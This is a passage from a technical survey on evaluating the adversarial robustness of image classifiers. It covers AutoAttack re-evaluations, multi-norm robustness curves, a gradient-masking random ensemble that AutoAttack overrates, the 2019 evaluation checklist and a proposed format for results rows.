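| Mądry and colleagues | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% |
| Kim and Wang | 57.2% | 56.6% | 35.9% | 35.4% | 61.3% | 34.2% |
| Pang and colleagues | 31.4% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 52.4% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% |

The choice of gradient attack makes little difference for adversarial training, in the first row, but a large difference for the other three, and no single attack is reliable on all of them. FAB failed on every image that the last network had classified correctly, while Square Attack removed most of that network's accuracy.

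Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 published models. For 48 of the 49 deterministic models, accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. For the remaining model, the two figures differed by only 0.03 points, and the original evaluation had used an attack that needed much more computation, with 180 restarts. In nine tests of randomised defences, accuracy was always lower than the papers had reported, by more than 10 points in seven.

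The smallest drops in accuracy mean little, because some papers had used only part of the test set and Croce and Hein had to retrain some networks themselves. The large drops changed the ranking. Among the 25 CIFAR-10 models they tested at 8/255, the five highest reported accuracies ranged from 58.6% to 68.7%. Under AutoAttack, four of those five models scored lower than Mądry and colleagues' network, which fell from a reported 47.0% to 44.0%.

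These evaluations used top-1 accuracy and one norm per model, so AutoAttack corrects for weak attacks only within a threat model chosen by someone else. Randomised defences needed a modified version, for which Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at each step, as in EOT, and left out FAB in most cases. FAB stops very close to the decision boundary, where a new random draw can easily restore the right answer.

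### Accuracy at more than one budget

A single robust accuracy figure measures a network's performance at one perturbation budget. Dong and colleagues plotted accuracy against the budget, and separately against the strength of the attack, for each defence in their benchmark. The curves show whether one defence is more accurate than the others across the whole range or only near the budget reported in a paper.

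RobustBench, the public collection of robust classifiers, uses AutoAttack to rank them at fixed budgets, with separate rankings for L2 and L-infinity. Scionis, Melis and colleagues still described it this way in *Adversarial Frontiers* in July 2026. Keeping the norms apart avoids the meaningless averages that Carlini criticised in DEEPSEC. But the two rankings do not give a union accuracy, and neither shows a network's weakness to L1 attacks.

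Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in all three norms, with the common budgets. These are four of their 20 networks:

| Norm used in training | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 10.3% | 70.9% | 67.8% |
| L2 | 43.1% | 77.1% | 44.1% |
| L1 | 52.0% | 62.2% | 35.5% |
| L1, L2 and L-infinity | 41.3% | 58.9% | 35.5% |

The first network ties for the highest L-infinity score of the 20 and does well in L2, but like the L-infinity-trained WideResNet-70-16, it is weak in L1.

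Scionis and colleagues propose replacing the fixed budget with minimum-norm attacks, the kind that minimise the change to each image. One run of such an attack gives the accuracy at every budget, and so the whole curve. They built a separate attack ensemble for each of L0, L1, L2 and L-infinity in three steps:

1. They ran a pool of seven attack algorithms, with random restarts and targeted versions, on 17 robust networks. For each image they kept the smallest change that any attack had found.
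2. They built up an ensemble by repeatedly giving more computation to whichever attack brought the result closest to those smallest changes, per unit of computation spent.
3. They stopped at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 passes through the network per image, so that users can choose how much to spend, and tested the three ensembles on 13 other networks.

At the standard budgets, the largest ensemble was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 of those networks in L2 and on 10 in L1. In L-infinity it was at least as strong on only five, and it left accuracy 0.2 points higher on average than AutoAttack did. AutoAttack therefore remains a good choice for the most common test, an L-infinity attack at the usual budget. Over the whole L-infinity curve, however, the new ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of the 13 networks. There is no L0 comparison because AutoAttack has no L0 version.

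As the budget varied, 17 of the 20 networks moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking on CIFAR-10, and all ten moved by at least two in the L-infinity ranking on ImageNet. Some of this movement is unimportant, because at very small budgets the ranking mostly reflects accuracy on unaltered images. Scionis and colleagues observed only one L-infinity case in which two curves crossed above the standard budget, so an L-infinity ranking at that budget may hold up fairly well against stronger attackers.

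The choice of norm affected the rankings more. To rank networks without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues measured the area under each curve and divided it by the area for a hypothetical defence that is as robust on every image as the best network in the pool. By this score, the CIFAR-10 network that ranked first in L-infinity was 13th in L0, 14th in L1 and 16th in L2. An L1-trained network ranked in the top three in L0, L1 and L2 but 16th in L-infinity. The ImageNet rankings were more consistent, with the same three networks near the top in all four norms.

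The framework uses only gradient-based attacks, so Scionis and colleagues warn that it does not faithfully evaluate defences that mask gradients. Its scores would also change with a different set of attacks or networks.

One proposal for saving computation is to reject a new defence if its curve after 4,000 passes is already lower than an established defence's curve after 12,000, because further attacks can only lower the new defence's curve. This rule needs care because both curves are upper bounds. The established defence may look better only because the attacks in the pool work badly on it, and a different attack could reverse the order.

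### A random ensemble that AutoAttack misjudged

In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) produced an extreme example of a defence that a standard test overrates. They placed a small denoising network before an existing classifier and trained only the denoiser, for at most one pass through the data and with extremely small updates. The denoiser hardly changed the image, but it made the combined network's gradients almost useless to an attacker.

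They also combined three such networks into a random ensemble, which picks one of the three at random to answer each query. The table gives accuracies on 500 CIFAR-10 images with an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The classifiers behind the front ends had already been adversarially trained with a budget of 2/255.

| Attack | One network with front end | Random ensemble of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
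| AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| The same attacks plus Square Attack | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Adaptive attack | 15.2% | 18.2% |

Square Attack exposes much of the problem with the single network because it does not need gradients. The random ensemble defeats Square Attack too, probably because the attack decides which changes to keep by comparing outputs that may come from different networks. Boytsov and colleagues ran the gradient-based attacks on the ensemble with AutoAttack's setting for randomised defences. This setting averages gradients over random draws, which removes noise but cannot restore information that all three front ends hide.

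The best CIFAR-10 network in the RobustBench ranking that Boytsov and colleagues used for comparison had 71.1% accuracy under AutoAttack. The ensemble scored 90.8%, almost 20 points higher, although its true robust accuracy is at most about 18%. RobustBench does not accept randomised models, so the ensemble could not have entered. Researchers can still run AutoAttack on a randomised defence and publish the result. The standard version prints a warning when they do, but Boytsov and colleagues consider it easy to miss.

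Because the front end barely changes the image, Boytsov and colleagues computed adversarial examples on the classifiers without the front end, using AutoAttack's version of PGD, and then gave the finished images to the full ensemble. The calculation resembles a vanilla attack, but it is adaptive because they chose it knowing how the defence worked. An attack through the whole defence is therefore not always the strongest one, and a paper should also report a transfer attack from the undefended network.

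Random ensembles do not always withstand AutoAttack. Boytsov and colleagues built one from three different adversarially trained architectures without front ends, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 29% to 47%, depending on the training budget. This is slightly below the average accuracy of the individual networks under PGD. The 90.8% figure came from combining randomness with severe gradient masking.

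Plotting accuracy against budget would have revealed the problem. When Boytsov and colleagues raised the budget to 1, which lets the attacker change every pixel to any value, the accuracy of the networks with front ends still did not fall to zero, a warning sign of gradient masking.

### The 2019 checklist

The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues directly covers single-norm attacks and missing ensemble attacks, but it has no item on top-k accuracy. It does include items on stating the attacker's goal and on adapting the loss so that the attack causes the intended kind of error. For a paper that reports top-5 accuracy, following both items would mean running a top-5 attack, but researchers could tick both without noticing this.

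Under the checklist, a paper should state a precise threat model and justify any limit on the perturbation, but it need not test its defence under every norm. A paper that claims general robustness should also test the defence on rotations, shifts, common image corruptions and random noise, without training on them. Carlini and colleagues add that comparing an L-infinity defence with an L0 defence is not meaningful. They suggest starting with EAD for L1 attacks, Carlini and Wagner's attack for L2 and PGD for L-infinity.

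For randomised defences, they ask for attacks that work across many random settings and for a statement of what the attacker knows about those settings. They also recommend checking the attack with the randomness fixed to one value. If the attack fails even then, it is probably broken. Once it succeeds, the researcher can restore the randomness gradually and watch how the success rate changes. An attack on one fixed value therefore tests the attack and gives little evidence about the defence.

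Besides the image-by-image count, the checklist has several items that would have prevented problems described above. It recommends plotting accuracy against budget and checking that doubling the number of attack steps does not raise the success rate. If a later attack has lowered a defence's accuracy from 99% to 80%, new papers should use the 80% for comparison. A paper that quotes 96.9% for random resizing and padding without mentioning the later 0.0% breaks this rule.

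Carlini and colleagues ask readers not to follow their list mechanically, because each item has to make sense for the defence being evaluated. They warn that the items are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. A useless defence could satisfy all of them, and the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, among the strongest defences at the time, failed to satisfy some.

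Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow these guidelines could evaluate their defences poorly. They concluded that the field needed a test with nothing to tune, and recommended AutoAttack as a minimum for every new defence. An automatic test catches careless tuning, as the 13 drops of more than 10 points show, but finding the mistake in the front-end ensemble's evaluation required someone to ask why the attack was failing. Independent re-evaluation would help with both kinds of mistake, but Carlini and colleagues counted only one paper re-evaluating existing defences for every ten that proposed new ones.

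### A model results row

Most of the misreadings in these examples arise because a table gives an accuracy without the conditions under which it was measured. A results row can state those conditions in seven short entries. The accompanying table gives these entries for two published results: AutoAttack on the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, and the EOT attack by Athalye and colleagues on Inception-v3 with random resizing and padding.

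| Entry | Adversarial training | Random resizing and padding |
|---|---|---|
| Metric | Top-1 accuracy | Top-1 accuracy |
| Attack objective | Any wrong label | One randomly chosen wrong label |
| Norm | L-infinity | L-infinity |
| Budget | 8/255 | 8/256 |
| Test images | Full CIFAR-10 test set | 1,000 random ImageNet images |
| Treatment of randomness | Defence has none | EOT; image lost only if wrong on ten draws out of ten |
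| Per-image worst case | Yes, over four attacks | No, one attack only |
| **Accuracy under attack** | **44.0%** | **0.0%** |

Each row appears as a column so that the table fits the page. As the entries show, the two accuracies come from different datasets and attacks, so they do not rank the defences.

If a paper reports top-5 accuracy, the metric entry should read "top-5" and the attack entry should describe an attack that pushes the true label out of the top five. If the attack entry still reads "any wrong label", the attack's goal did not match the metric. A paper that tests three norms needs a row for each, plus a fourth for union accuracy. For a randomised defence, attacks with and without EOT belong in separate rows so that their scores are not confused.
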